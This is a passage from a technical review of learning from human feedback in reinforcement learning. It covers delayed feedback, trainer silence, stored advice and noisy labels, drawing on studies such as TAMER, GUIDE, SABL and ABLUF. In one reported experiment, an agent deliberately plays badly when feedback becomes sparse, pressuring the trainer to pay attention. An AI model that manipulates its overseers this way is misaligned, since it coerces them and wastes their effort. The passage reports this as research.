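Suppose the trainer sends +1, the model so far predicts 0 for everything, and each state-action pair has its own weight. With α = 0.1, the predicted approval rises by 0.025 for the second most recent action, by 0.0375 for each of the two before it, and not at all for the most recent one. Without credit assignment, the predicted approval for the most recent action would have risen by the full 0.1.

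If the trainer meant only one of these actions, at least 62.5% of the credit went to the wrong ones. The method can still work because these errors tend to average out. The intended action falls inside the window nearly every time, while the actions around it vary and receive both praise and criticism. In Mountain Car, neighbouring steps also usually require the same push. Knox and Stone admit that a signal will sometimes refer to more than one action, but they expect this to do little harm, since the credit is spread over recent events anyway.

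### When the assumed delay is wrong

The credits are only as accurate as the assumed density of feedback delays. Trainers take time to react, and they may also wait to see how an action turns out before giving feedback.

This happened in Bowling, an Atari game. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that could learn from the images on the screen. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, and they assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 4 seconds, so each press of the button affected about 76 steps. They also changed the update. TAMER compares the signal with one prediction for the blended features, whereas Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each step separately and multiplies the squared error by that step's credit:

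loss = c [ Ĥ(s, a) − h ]²

The program stored every signal along with the steps it might refer to, and kept retraining on this store between signals.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER on the same images learned nothing useful in that time, probably because its model is linear, so the comparison is not evidence about delays.

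Eight trainers used Deep TAMER in a bowling game with a shorter assumed delay, a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.56 seconds that Knox and Stone had suggested. Their agents did worse than those trained with a wider distribution. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, typically 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution puts only about 0.6% of its credit in that range, compared with 53% for the wider one, so nearly all the credit went to whatever the agent did while the ball was already rolling. The comparison covered only seventeen sessions, but a worse result is to be expected when so little credit reaches the important actions.

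With a wide window, every signal also reaches dozens of steps that the trainer did not mean. This is probably tolerable in Bowling, where only a few actions in each throw affect the score. In a game where the right action changes several times a second, a four-second window would apply almost every signal to both good and bad actions.

No window of past actions can handle feedback given in advance. The signal goes to earlier actions instead, as happened when players in Sophie's Kitchen praised a bowl before Sophie picked it up. Similarly, a trainer might see the car slowing near the top of the left slope and press "good" to encourage it to turn. The program then raises the predicted approval of the last few pushes to the left. Because the model generalises to nearby states, the car may turn later on its next attempt. To credit the signal to the right action, the program would have to detect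 that the trainer was looking ahead and hold the signal until the next action. It is simpler to give the trainer a separate way to suggest actions.

### Twenty students and one car

Ordinary delay may also affect suggestions less. The main evidence is a trial that Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained a Q-learning agent on Mountain Car. Ten of them evaluated the agent's last action, adding 1 to its reward if they agreed with it and subtracting 1 if they disagreed. The other ten chose left or right for the agent's next step, and the agent followed their choice. Both groups could also do nothing.

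At each step, the students had 500 milliseconds to press a key, and they could lengthen or shorten this window by 25%. Each student trained for one episode and stopped when the agent seemed to have learned the task or when they got tired. Everyone had a five-minute introduction beforehand that explained how to solve the problem, so most of their mistakes should not have come from ignorance. Because the best strategy is to keep pushing in the direction the car is already moving, the researchers could check every judgement against the right answer.

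The exact results appear in Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, who used them to build realistic simulated trainers:

| | Evaluation | Action advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.470% | 94.870% |
| Availability | 26.860% | 47.316% |

The students who evaluated actions were no more accurate than a coin toss, even though they knew the strategy. Those who gave advice were nearly always right and took part almost twice as often. They were also more confident in their accuracy and felt that the agent followed them better. Most students in both groups were content with the amount of time they had spent.

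The evaluations also leaned towards praise. On average 66.22% were positive, and individual students ranged from 57.14% to 100%.

Bignold and colleagues suggest that latency explains much of the gap in accuracy. Suppose the car is rolling right and the agent pushes left. A student in the advice group presses the key for "right" too late, so the program applies the advice to the next step. The car is still rolling right, so the advice is still correct. A student in the evaluation group presses "disagree" just as late. By then the untrained agent, which chooses more or less at random, may have switched to pushing right, in which case the program penalises the correct action.

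A rough calculation shows how much late feedback could reduce accuracy. The agent has three actions in each state: push left, push right or do nothing. Suppose it picks among them at random, only one is right, and the trainer judges every action correctly but each evaluation arrives one step late. The evaluation fits the new action if both actions were right (probability 1/9) or both were wrong (probability 4/9). Accuracy would fall from 100% to about 56%, not far above what the trial found.

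The location of the mistakes offers some support for delay as a cause. Bignold and colleagues mapped accuracy across the car's positions and speeds. Wrong advice was concentrated in the middle of the map, where the best action changes and late advice should therefore go wrong. The accuracy of evaluations varied widely with no clear pattern, which either delay or confusion would produce.

The gap may have other causes. Bignold and colleagues point out that a student giving advice could follow a rule, while one giving evaluations had to assess the agent's latest action each time. Generous praise may also have lowered accuracy, because most of an untrained agent's actions are wrong. A direct test of whether late feedback contributed would be to move every evaluation back by one step and see whether accuracy rises.

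The trial was also small. With ten people in each group, Bignold and colleagues counted differences as statistically significant up to a p-value of 0.1146, instead of the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really alike.) That threshold is the p-value of one of their own comparisons, which measured how well students felt the agent followed them. The difference in availability, with a p-value of 0.1097, would not be significant at the usual limit, though the difference in accuracy is large enough to be significant at almost any limit. Even so, students gave feedback on an average of 9.15 steps, so each person's accuracy is based on very few judgements.

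Mountain Car also suits late advice unusually well, because the right action stays the same for many steps. In a task where the right action changed at every step, advice that arrived one step late would always be wrong, while a late evaluation could still be right by chance. The trial is good evidence that people can evaluate a fast, erratic agent very badly, but weaker evidence that advice would be twice as accurate in other tasks.

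### Feedback without a break

A newer approach has the trainer give feedback continuously, which avoids the question of which action a key press belongs to. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the trainer moves a mouse pointer up and down a scale while watching the agent, and the program reads a value between −1 and 1 at every decision. It then shifts the record back by a fixed delay d, so that the value at time t + d is assigned to the action at time t.

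Zhang and colleagues set d to 2 seconds for a version of Bowling and to 1 second for two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, in which the agent has to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent. They chose these numbers by trying the games themselves. A single number is easier to set than a probability density. A small error in it probably does less harm than it would with key presses, because a continuous rating often changes little from one moment to the next.

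The program adds the shifted feedback to the environment's reward. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the feedback, so training can continue after the person leaves. Fifty people with no knowledge of the algorithms or the games took part. In the main comparison, each method received 10 minutes of human feedback, followed by 10 minutes without it. In the maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than those of agents trained with an improved version of Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the methods performed about equally well.

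Only part of this advantage, if any, comes from how GUIDE handles delay. Its agents also learned from the environment's reward, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from the trainer. A fair test of the fixed shift would change only how the program matches feedback to actions.

People also differ in how fast they respond. Before the games, everyone took cognitive tests, including one that required them to click as soon as the screen changed colour. Those who reacted faster tended to train better Hide-and-Seek agents, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because their feedback matched the agent's actions more closely. If so, the same one-second shift was too short for some trainers or too long for others. One improvement would be to measure each trainer's delay first and set d to match.

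*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the recordings of these 50 people. Ji and Chen found that trainers often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times, but that a person's scores were fairly consistent within a few seconds. They therefore took ten consecutive clips at a time, covering five seconds, and turned the scores into 45 pairwise comparisons, counting a pair as a tie if its scores differed by less than 5% of the scale. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to continue training the agent after the human feedback had ended.

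With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests, this worked better than GUIDE's own reward model in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. A third version, in which the reward models of all 50 trainers voted on each comparison, got the best results. In both maze games, agents trained this way beat agents trained with a detailed reward that experts had designed.

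Comparing nearby scores helps when a trainer's standards change over several minutes, but it does not correct a wrong delay, because Pref-GUIDE still relies on the fixed shift. If a score was meant for behaviour a second earlier, the comparison attaches it to the wrong clip, as the original method did. Voting may reduce the damage, since 50 people are unlikely to be late by exactly the same amount, but the experiments did not test this.

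### Taking over too late

Corrections don't have the same matching problem, because the person shows the right action in the state where it applies. But a late correction covers the wrong part of the task. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path. If the supervisor takes over just before the robot hits a tree, it learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path.

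To measure the effect of late feedback, researchers trained a simulated humanoid on three sets of corrections of equal size, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. The humanoid earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. All the corrections came from the same expert, so the drop in reward was due to the delay.

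Zhu and colleagues also had people supervise simulated cars. They sometimes failed to react in time. In other cases they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. This delay was deliberate, like that of the trainers who waited for the pins to fall, so faster reflexes would not have shortened it.

The proposed remedy is to ask the supervisor how late each takeover was, either at the time or afterwards. The scale has four levels:

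- 1: the agent has made a minor mistake.
- 2: it has made a serious one, such as an error that will cause a crash within ten steps.
- 3: it is about to fail unless someone steps in immediately.
- 4: it has already crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent it.

The program uses these labels to compare stretches of driving. It assumes that a stretch that led to a takeover was worse than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as attentive during the second. For example, if one stretch ended in a level 3 takeover and a supervisor who would have stepped in at level 1 let another pass, the first was almost certainly worse. From many such pairs, the program learns a cost for each action in each state, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as other preference methods. It then trains the car to imitate the corrections and to avoid high-cost actions, including those long before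 the takeover.

On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of test drives, compared with 85% for cars that only imitated the corrections. With rougher labels, the rate rose to 58%. Some of the improvement came from data collected during extra driving without a supervisor, and the rate was 50% when that data was left out. The gains were smaller elsewhere, from 36% to 24% at a roundabout and from 45% to 40% at an intersection. The highway result took more than 2,200 takeovers, so the method saves the supervisor little time, if any.

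The timing of a takeover can also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes the timing of feedback as a threshold on a person's tolerance for error. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) tested how much a program can learn from this timing, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements.

Each correction gave two kinds of comparison. The first assumes that the person preferred the corrected movement to what the robot had planned to do next. The second covers the period before the person took over, and assumes either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse or that it improved for a while and then got worse. Models trained on the first kind were particularly good at inferring the person's goal, while models trained on the second were good at predicting when someone would step in. A model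 trained on both did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

Wang tested these predictions but did not use them to train a robot, so it is not yet clear how much they would improve its behaviour. The method also assumes that people were watching the robot and took over when they had seen enough to justify it. If a supervisor was looking at a phone, the moment of the takeover is poor evidence of when the robot started to go wrong.

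## When the trainer is absent or silent

When a thermostat turns on the heater at 65°F and gets no feedback, the trainer may have left the room, may be too tired or bored to respond, or may be satisfied and have nothing to add. An agent should treat these cases differently. If the trainer has left, the silence contains no information about the heater. If the trainer is bored, it contains very little, and the agent might do better to ask for feedback less often. Silence amounts to approval only if the trainer is watching and satisfied. Even an attentive trainer's silence can mean disapproval, because some people praise good actions and ignore bad ones.

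Silence is also common. The students who evaluated the car in Bignold and colleagues' trial responded to only about 27% of its actions.

### Why trainers go quiet

Many trainers leave early. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to teach an animated dog over the internet. In their first study, 71 of 126 people finished training at least one dog, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. Nobody knows why the others stopped, but designers who rely on unpaid trainers at home should expect to lose a large share of them.

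Trainers who stay often give less feedback over time. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues) reports earlier findings that people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little afterwards, but players in Sophie's Kitchen gave more as training went on. A decline doesn't necessarily mean fatigue. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which the learner's mistakes could raise the rate of feedback again. Trainers who had stopped paying attention would have missed those mistakes, so some of the earlier silence probably meant that trainers were satisfied.

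But a trainer who falls silent because the job seems finished may be leaving the agent with a lot to learn. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher arranged two paper cutouts on a table and told Simon whether they made a house. When Simon asked no questions, people overestimated how much it had learned, and only 6 of the 24 taught the concept exactly.

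### How many questions people will put up with

Simon could also ask for examples, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" It chose examples on which the remaining possible definitions of the concept disagreed most. Each person taught it in four ways:

- Simon asked nothing.
- Simon asked a question after every example.
- Simon asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing, or when few useful examples were left.
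- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When the robot Simon asked a question after every example, some people felt bombarded or less important to the process. Others found this the easiest way to teach, including one who said it was "really easy because I didn't have to think". Questions at irregular moments struck some teachers as random. When people had to choose between irregular questions and giving permission for each question, two-thirds preferred to give permission.

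Still, people enjoyed all three arrangements with questions more than the one without, which one person called "very dull". The robot also learned more accurately with questions. People answered a larger share of the questions when Simon asked constantly, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to ignore more. One possible reason is that Simon could request only one new cutout at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for a useless example on the way to a useful one. Such questions were more common in the other two arrangements, and teachers often noticed and declined them.

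The questions did not save time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. The comparison is also imperfect, because everyone taught without questions first and each arrangement used a different concept, so practice and the concept's difficulty could explain part of the difference. Simon was learning to classify objects rather than to act, and four short lessons can't show how people would feel after hundreds of questions. Still, the results suggest that people mind pointless questions and a loss of control more than questions themselves.

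### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

An agent can also try to hold a trainer's attention without asking for anything. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues tested this with 51 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Some trainers saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart above the board showing either the agent's performance in past and current games or its uncertainty about each move.

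The program measured uncertainty by how much the current state differed from states in which the trainer had already given feedback. It found the three nearest such states, at distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, and calculated

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

People who saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty or performance trained for longer and gave more feedback than people who saw no chart. Those with the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback, but their agents played worse than agents trained without one. The performance chart improved the agents' play, and people who saw it concentrated their feedback on a narrower range of similar states than the others did.

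Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure". People try to improve whatever number they are shown, and the uncertainty number was easy to lower without teaching anything. Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 6, so that U is 3.2. If the trainer presses either button, the current state joins the list at distance 0. The nearest three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 1.2. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether the feedback was right or wrong.

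In an earlier experiment they describe, the agent deliberately chose bad moves whenever feedback became sparse, in effect punishing the trainer for not paying attention. Trainers responded with more feedback, but the agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents. In both experiments, the amount of feedback was a poor predictor of how well the agent learned. Engineers who want to hold a trainer's attention should probably show the trainer the result they want to improve.

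### What an agent can infer from silence

Most algorithms do not try to interpret missing feedback. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent. Other programs, including Cobot, count silence as a reward of zero, which gradually erases what the trainer has taught. If an agent's estimate for an action is the average of all its rewards, nine silences shrink the estimate from 1 to 0.1 after one "good" and from −1 to −0.1 after one "bad". The agent then rates an action that the trainer rejected as nearly neutral.

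Loftin and colleagues treat silence as evidence instead. Their model describes a trainer's habits with two numbers: how often the trainer stays silent after an action that they consider right, and how often after one that they consider wrong. Suppose a trainer praises 30% of right actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, and never misjudges an action. Silence then follows 70% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent gave an action a 50% chance of being right beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

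P(right | silence) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.875

A trainer with the opposite habit praises 90% of right actions and punishes 30% of wrong ones. Silence follows 10% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones, and the same calculation gives 0.125. An agent that assumes the wrong habit will draw nearly the opposite conclusion from every silence.

Trainers also make mistakes. If the first trainer misjudges 10% of actions, they stay silent after 64% of right actions and 16% of wrong ones, and the chance that an action met with silence is right falls from 0.875 to 0.8.

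Absence is a bigger problem because the model does not distinguish an absent trainer from a silent one. Suppose the first trainer, who again makes no mistakes, is away for half of the session. Silence now follows 85% of right actions and 55% of wrong ones, so on average it raises the chance that an action is right only from 0.5 to 0.61. The correct figure is 0.875 while the trainer is watching and 0.5 while they are away, so the average is wrong at every moment. An agent that always treats the trainer as watching would assign a 99.7% probability to an action being right after three silences in a row, even if the trainer was away. A program with information about when the trainer was present could ignore silences during absences.

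### Learning the trainer's habits

An agent rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance. The basic algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), needs the designer to set them. A second version, I-SABL, infers them during training. Suppose the dog already knows from repeated praise that it should run left when a rat comes from the left. The program can then check how often the trainer stayed silent after that correct move, and use the answer to interpret silence elsewhere. It does this in a loop:

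1. Start with a guess at the right action for every situation.
2. Work out how probable each combination of habits is, given that guess and the record of feedback so far.
3. Score each action in each situation as α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences, and choose the action with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choices stop changing.

The weight β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent mostly after right actions, and negative if mostly after wrong ones. If the trainer were known to be the first one, with the 10% error rate, each silence would count about 63% as much as one instance of praise.

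To test the algorithms, Loftin and colleagues had people teach the dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of 12 places, and the dog ran in one of four directions. In the first study, 53% of the dogs that used SABL learned the right response to all 12 places, compared with 17% of those that used an algorithm that ignored silence, as TAMER does, and 19% of those that used one that counted silence as zero.

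This result provides little evidence about silence, however, because SABL ignored silence too. Its designers had set it to assume that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. SABL treats each signal as evidence about which action is right, and it keeps only the last signal for each action, so a trainer can immediately correct a mistaken signal.

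The second study is a better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL. Half of the I-SABL dogs learned all 12 responses, compared with 23% of the SABL dogs. The two algorithms were about equally fast at reaching 50% and 75% of the right responses, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This makes sense, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what silence means.

These trainers were well suited to I-SABL. Many came from dog-training forums, where people often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In 125 of the 227 training sessions across both studies, trainers mostly praised right actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only 6 did they punish mistakes and ignore successes, and in 3 they rarely responded at all.

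Loftin and colleagues later recruited paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and offered a bonus if the agent learned well. In 446 of 519 sessions (86%), the trainer usually responded to both right and wrong actions. Whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made little difference. Silence is rarer with trainers like these, and there is less to gain from interpreting it. No single default reading of silence would have suited both groups, which is a good reason to infer each trainer's habits.

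### Silence about actions that are nearly right

Loftin and colleagues' model divides actions into right and wrong, but some wrong actions are better than others. A lamp at 60% brightness is nearly right for someone who prefers 70%, and that person may well approve of it. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, therefore make the trainer's response depend on d, the distance between the agent's action and the one the trainer would like best:

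P(praise) = μ₊ e^(−d²/2σ²)

P(criticism) = μ₋ [ 1 − (1 − ε) e^(−d²/2σ²) ]

P(silence) = 1 − P(praise) − P(criticism)

Here μ₊ is the chance of praise for the best action, μ₋ is the highest possible chance of criticism, and σ sets how quickly approval fades with distance. The small constant ε, set to 0.01, leaves a slight chance that the trainer criticises even the best action. With μ₊ = 0.3, μ₋ = 0.9 and σ = 1, which resembles the first trainer above, the probabilities are:

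| Distance from the best action | Praise | Criticism | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| 2 | 4% | 78% | 18% |
| 3 | under 1% | 89% | 11% |

The ABLUF algorithm treats silence as a sign that the agent is close to the right action. It estimates the preferred action and σ from past feedback, while averaging over the possible values of μ₊ and μ₋.

Forty students used ABLUF to set the brightness of a lamp for reading, watching videos and talking. It found the level they liked in an average of 5.96 steps per activity, compared with 8.21 for I-SABL and 14.72 for a standard algorithm that counted silence as zero. When the students set the lamp directly, they took 7.85 steps because they tended to overshoot. ABLUF also did better than the other two algorithms in a separate experiment in which 40 people trained a virtual dog.

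The students in the lamp experiment withheld feedback by pressing a button marked "No Feedback", which someone who has left the room or lost interest can't do. The experiment therefore tested a deliberate neutral answer rather than silence. I-SABL also had access to those answers, so ABLUF's advantage over it probably came from allowing for actions that are nearly right.

He and colleagues suggest that silence can mean "not bad", but in their model the probability of silence either rises or falls steadily with distance. The model therefore cannot represent a trainer who praises the best actions, criticises the worst and says nothing about those in between.

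### Reusing advice while the trainer is away

An agent still has to act when its trainer is silent, however it interprets the silence. TAMER agents and agents with a reward model can keep using their model's predictions, but nobody is correcting the model, and it becomes less reliable as the agent reaches situations unlike those the trainer judged.

If the trainer gives action advice, the agent can simply store it. Ordinary advice is good for one step, so a trainer who says "push right" must say it again the next time the car reaches the same state. Bignold and colleagues developed *persistent advice* to avoid this. At each step, the agent does the following:

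1. If the trainer recommends an action, the agent takes it and stores it with the current state.
2. If the trainer is silent, the agent looks for stored advice on that state.
3. If it finds some, it follows the advice with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode.
4. Otherwise, it acts as an ordinary Q-learning agent would, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.

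One study tested advice storage in Mountain Car, using simulated trainers that matched the accuracy and availability of the students who had given advice. Agents that didn't store advice received an average of 134,590 pieces of it per experiment, while those that did received 255 and learned faster.

The set-up explains part of the reduction. The simulated trainer without storage kept advising on 47% of steps even after the agent had learned the task, when a person would have stopped. The program divided the track into 400 states, and the trainer with storage could advise only once in each. Even so, one person could realistically give a few hundred pieces of advice, but not 134,590.

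### From single states to rules

The trainer can save more effort by giving a rule that covers many states. In the rule-based version, the agent shows the trainer the current state and the action it intends to take. If the trainer agrees, nothing changes. Otherwise, the program shows the earlier state that led to the existing advice and how it differs from the current one. The trainer then recommends a new action and picks the difference that justifies it. The program adds this as an exception to the old rule, so the trainer never has to look through the whole set of rules. The agent follows stored rules with the same declining probability as other stored advice.

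Two rules are enough for Mountain Car: push right when the car is moving right, and otherwise push left. Bignold and colleagues compared the two kinds of stored advice using simulated trainers that knew different amounts about the task:

| What the trainer could advise on | Advice on single states | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, whole track | 254 | 2 |
| Mountain Car, left slope | 227 | 3 |
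| Mountain Car, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Mountain Car, bottom of the valley | 45 | 3 |
| Simulated road car, avoiding obstacles | 232 | 2 |

In each row, the agents performed about equally well with either kind of advice. But a rule takes more thought than a key press, and the experiments did not measure how much more. At two seconds each, the 232 pieces of advice for the road car would take under eight minutes. Two rules would save time if each took less than about four minutes to write, which seems easy for this task. Writing rules would be harder in a task where the trainer can recognise the right action but can't say what makes it right.

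Both methods need to recognise a state when it recurs, but camera images and continuous measurements rarely repeat exactly. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, group similar states into clusters and store advice for each cluster. When the trainer is silent, the agent finds the current state's cluster and may reuse its advice.

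In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, agents with this kind of memory finished learning about 100 episodes earlier than agents without it. A simulated household robot also learned slightly faster. But the trainer's workload did not fall, because the researchers kept the rate of advice the same, at about 47% of steps. The pole-balancing agents received 41,832 pieces of advice with memory and 40,976 without.

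However, a later summary, *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022), reports that agents with persistent advice needed the trainer on fewer than 1% of steps, and that broad advice cut the number of interactions from 232 to 2. Those figures come from stored advice in Mountain Car and from the two rules for the road car. Nobody has yet shown a similar reduction with clusters.

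### When the stored advice is wrong

A mistaken suggestion keeps affecting the agent if it is stored. Otherwise it affects one step, and the trainer will probably give better advice the next time. The simulated trainers in Mountain Car were right 94.87% of the time, so about 13 of their 255 stored suggestions would have been wrong. They never returned to a state on which they had already advised, so they could not correct themselves.

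Bignold and colleagues tested an agent that always followed its stored advice. The agent did well for the first few episodes because the car's momentum carried it past the occasional wrong push. As more wrong suggestions built up, the car could no longer gain enough speed to climb the hill.

The declining probability prevents this. If it dropped by five percentage points per episode and the car visited a certain state once in each, a mistake stored in the first episode would cause six or seven more wrong pushes before the agent stopped using stored advice altogether. Meanwhile, Q-learning keeps updating its estimates from the environment's reward, so the agent can discover that another action works better. With this safeguard, agents learned faster than an unassisted agent even when the stored evaluations were right only 48% of the time.

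The safeguard has limits. When simulated trainers gave action advice that was right only 47% of the time, agents that stored it did worse than agents that used it once, because they repeated the wrong actions more often. Agents with advice only about the bottom of the valley ended up worse than an unassisted agent, probably because their reliance on the advice declined too slowly. An agent whose only reward is the trainer's approval has no independent way to find a mistake once the trainer has left.

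Clusters can spread a mistake as well as prolong it. The pole-balancing agents divided all their experience into three clusters, so one wrong suggestion could affect a large share of the situations they met. The chance of reusing advice also fell quickly, because it dropped at every step instead of every episode. Nguyen and colleagues warn that keeping advice longer with so few clusters could stop an agent from learning the task. They suggest using stored advice to reduce the trainer's work only once the program can group states accurately enough.

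## Wrong and inconsistent feedback

Trainers also give wrong feedback. Someone training the thermostat may accidentally press "bad" instead of "good", and a random slip like this can happen at any temperature. Another person may judge the heater correctly at 60°F and 80°F but have no idea whether it should stay on at 69°F, so nearly all their mistakes come in the states that are hard to judge. Two people who share the room may also give opposite feedback without either being mistaken, because one likes it at 68°F and the other at 72°F.

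An agent that receives only button presses can't easily tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies. Extra feedback averages out random slips. It helps much less in hard states, and it can't settle a disagreement about the right temperature.

### How many labels it takes to outvote mistakes

In a simple model of trainer error, the agent collects n labels for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the heater should be on at 65°F, and goes with the majority. Each of the trainer's labels is right with probability C, and the mistakes are independent of each other.

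The majority can be wrong only if the share of right labels, which should be about C, comes out at ½ or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of such a large deviation:

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp( −2n (C − ½)² ) = exp( −n (2C − 1)² / 2 )

To keep this chance at or below 5%, the agent needs

n ≥ 2 ln 20 / (2C − 1)² ≈ 6 / (2C − 1)²

| Accuracy C | Labels that suffice for one question |
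|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 17 |
| 0.6 | 150 |
| 0.55 | 600 |
| 0.51 | 15,000 |

These figures are somewhat too high because the inequality covers the worst case. An exact calculation gives 3 labels at an accuracy of 0.9 and about 65 at 0.6. With either method, halving the trainer's margin over guessing roughly quadruples the number of labels.

A complete policy in Sophie's kitchen requires eleven hours of yes-or-no answers. With 10 labels for each answer, the time would rise to 111 hours, and with 150 it would rise to 1,667 hours.

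At an accuracy of 0.5, an agent can't learn from any number of labels. Below 0.5, more labels make the majority more likely to be wrong. If C is 0.4, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 labels is wrong 98% of the time. An agent that knew the trainer was usually wrong could reverse every label and get an accuracy of 0.6, but it would need other evidence to know this.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A trainer with an overall accuracy of 90% might always be right in 80% of states and guess in the rest. Collecting more labels per state then doesn't help, because the first label in an easy state is already right and every label in a hard state is a guess. A trainer with a fixed misconception is worse, because they give the same wrong label every time and the agent becomes more certain of it.

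### Weighing labels by the trainer's accuracy

An agent doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of labels before using them. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about an action instead of turning them into rewards. Let d be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

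P(action is right) = C^d / [ C^d + (1 − C)^d ]

Only the difference counts, so two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same answer as twelve and ten. (In practice, ten "wrong" labels out of 22 would be a good reason to doubt that C is 0.9.)

The formula gives the correct probability only if C matches the trainer's true accuracy. If a trainer gives two "right" labels (d = 2) and C is set to 0.9, the formula gives a probability of 0.988 that the action is right. If the trainer's true accuracy is 0.6, the probability should be only 0.692. That trainer would have to give 11 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to justify a probability of 0.988. The students who evaluated the car in Mountain Car were about 48% accurate, so two "right" labels from them would lower the probability slightly, to 0.47.

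Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, Advise, uses two estimates of the probability that each action is best, one from the trainer's labels and one from what the agent has learned from the environment's reward. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the agent's own experience gives "left" a 70% chance of being the better of two actions, but the trainer's labels favor "right" by two. If the trainer's accuracy is 0.6 but the agent assumes it is 0.9, the agent goes right 97% of the time instead of 49%, discarding most of what it has learned for itself.

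Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the trainer. When the trainer judged every action but was right only 55% of the time, Advise, which was given this accuracy as C, learned Pac-Man about as fast as an agent with no trainer. Agents that added the feedback to their reward learned more slowly than that agent. The other methods used settings tuned for perfect feedback, so better settings might have made the wrong feedback less harmful. But choosing those settings also requires an estimate of the trainer's accuracy.

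Griffith and colleagues then gave Advise the wrong value of C, its estimate of the trainer's accuracy. The trainer commented on half of all actions with an accuracy of 0.8. With an assumed accuracy of 0.55, the agent learned little faster than it would have alone. With an assumed accuracy of 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, probably because feedback was frequent enough for later labels to correct a mistake quickly. Griffith and colleagues warn that overrating a trainer can lead to a worse policy, especially if feedback is rare, and recommend an estimate only slightly above the true accuracy. They left the question of how to estimate a real person's accuracy for later work.

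### Thirty-six simulated trainers

The trainer's accuracy matters even more if the agent adds feedback to its reward. Bignold and colleagues measured this in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, using the Mountain Car task. They simulated 36 trainers, one for each combination of accuracy and availability, which both ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each trainer taught an agent from scratch 100 times, for 100 episodes each time. The environment gave a reward of −1 for every step until the car reached the goal. The trainer added 1 to the reward when it agreed with an action and subtracted 1 when it disagreed.

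A small amount of accurate feedback greatly improved the agent's performance, and further feedback helped less and less. Performance dropped most sharply when accuracy fell to 40%. A short calculation shows why. When the trainer comments, a right action earns an average bonus of C − (1 − C) = 2C − 1, and a wrong action earns the opposite. If the trainer comments on a share L of the steps, the average gap between right and wrong actions is

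2L(2C − 1)

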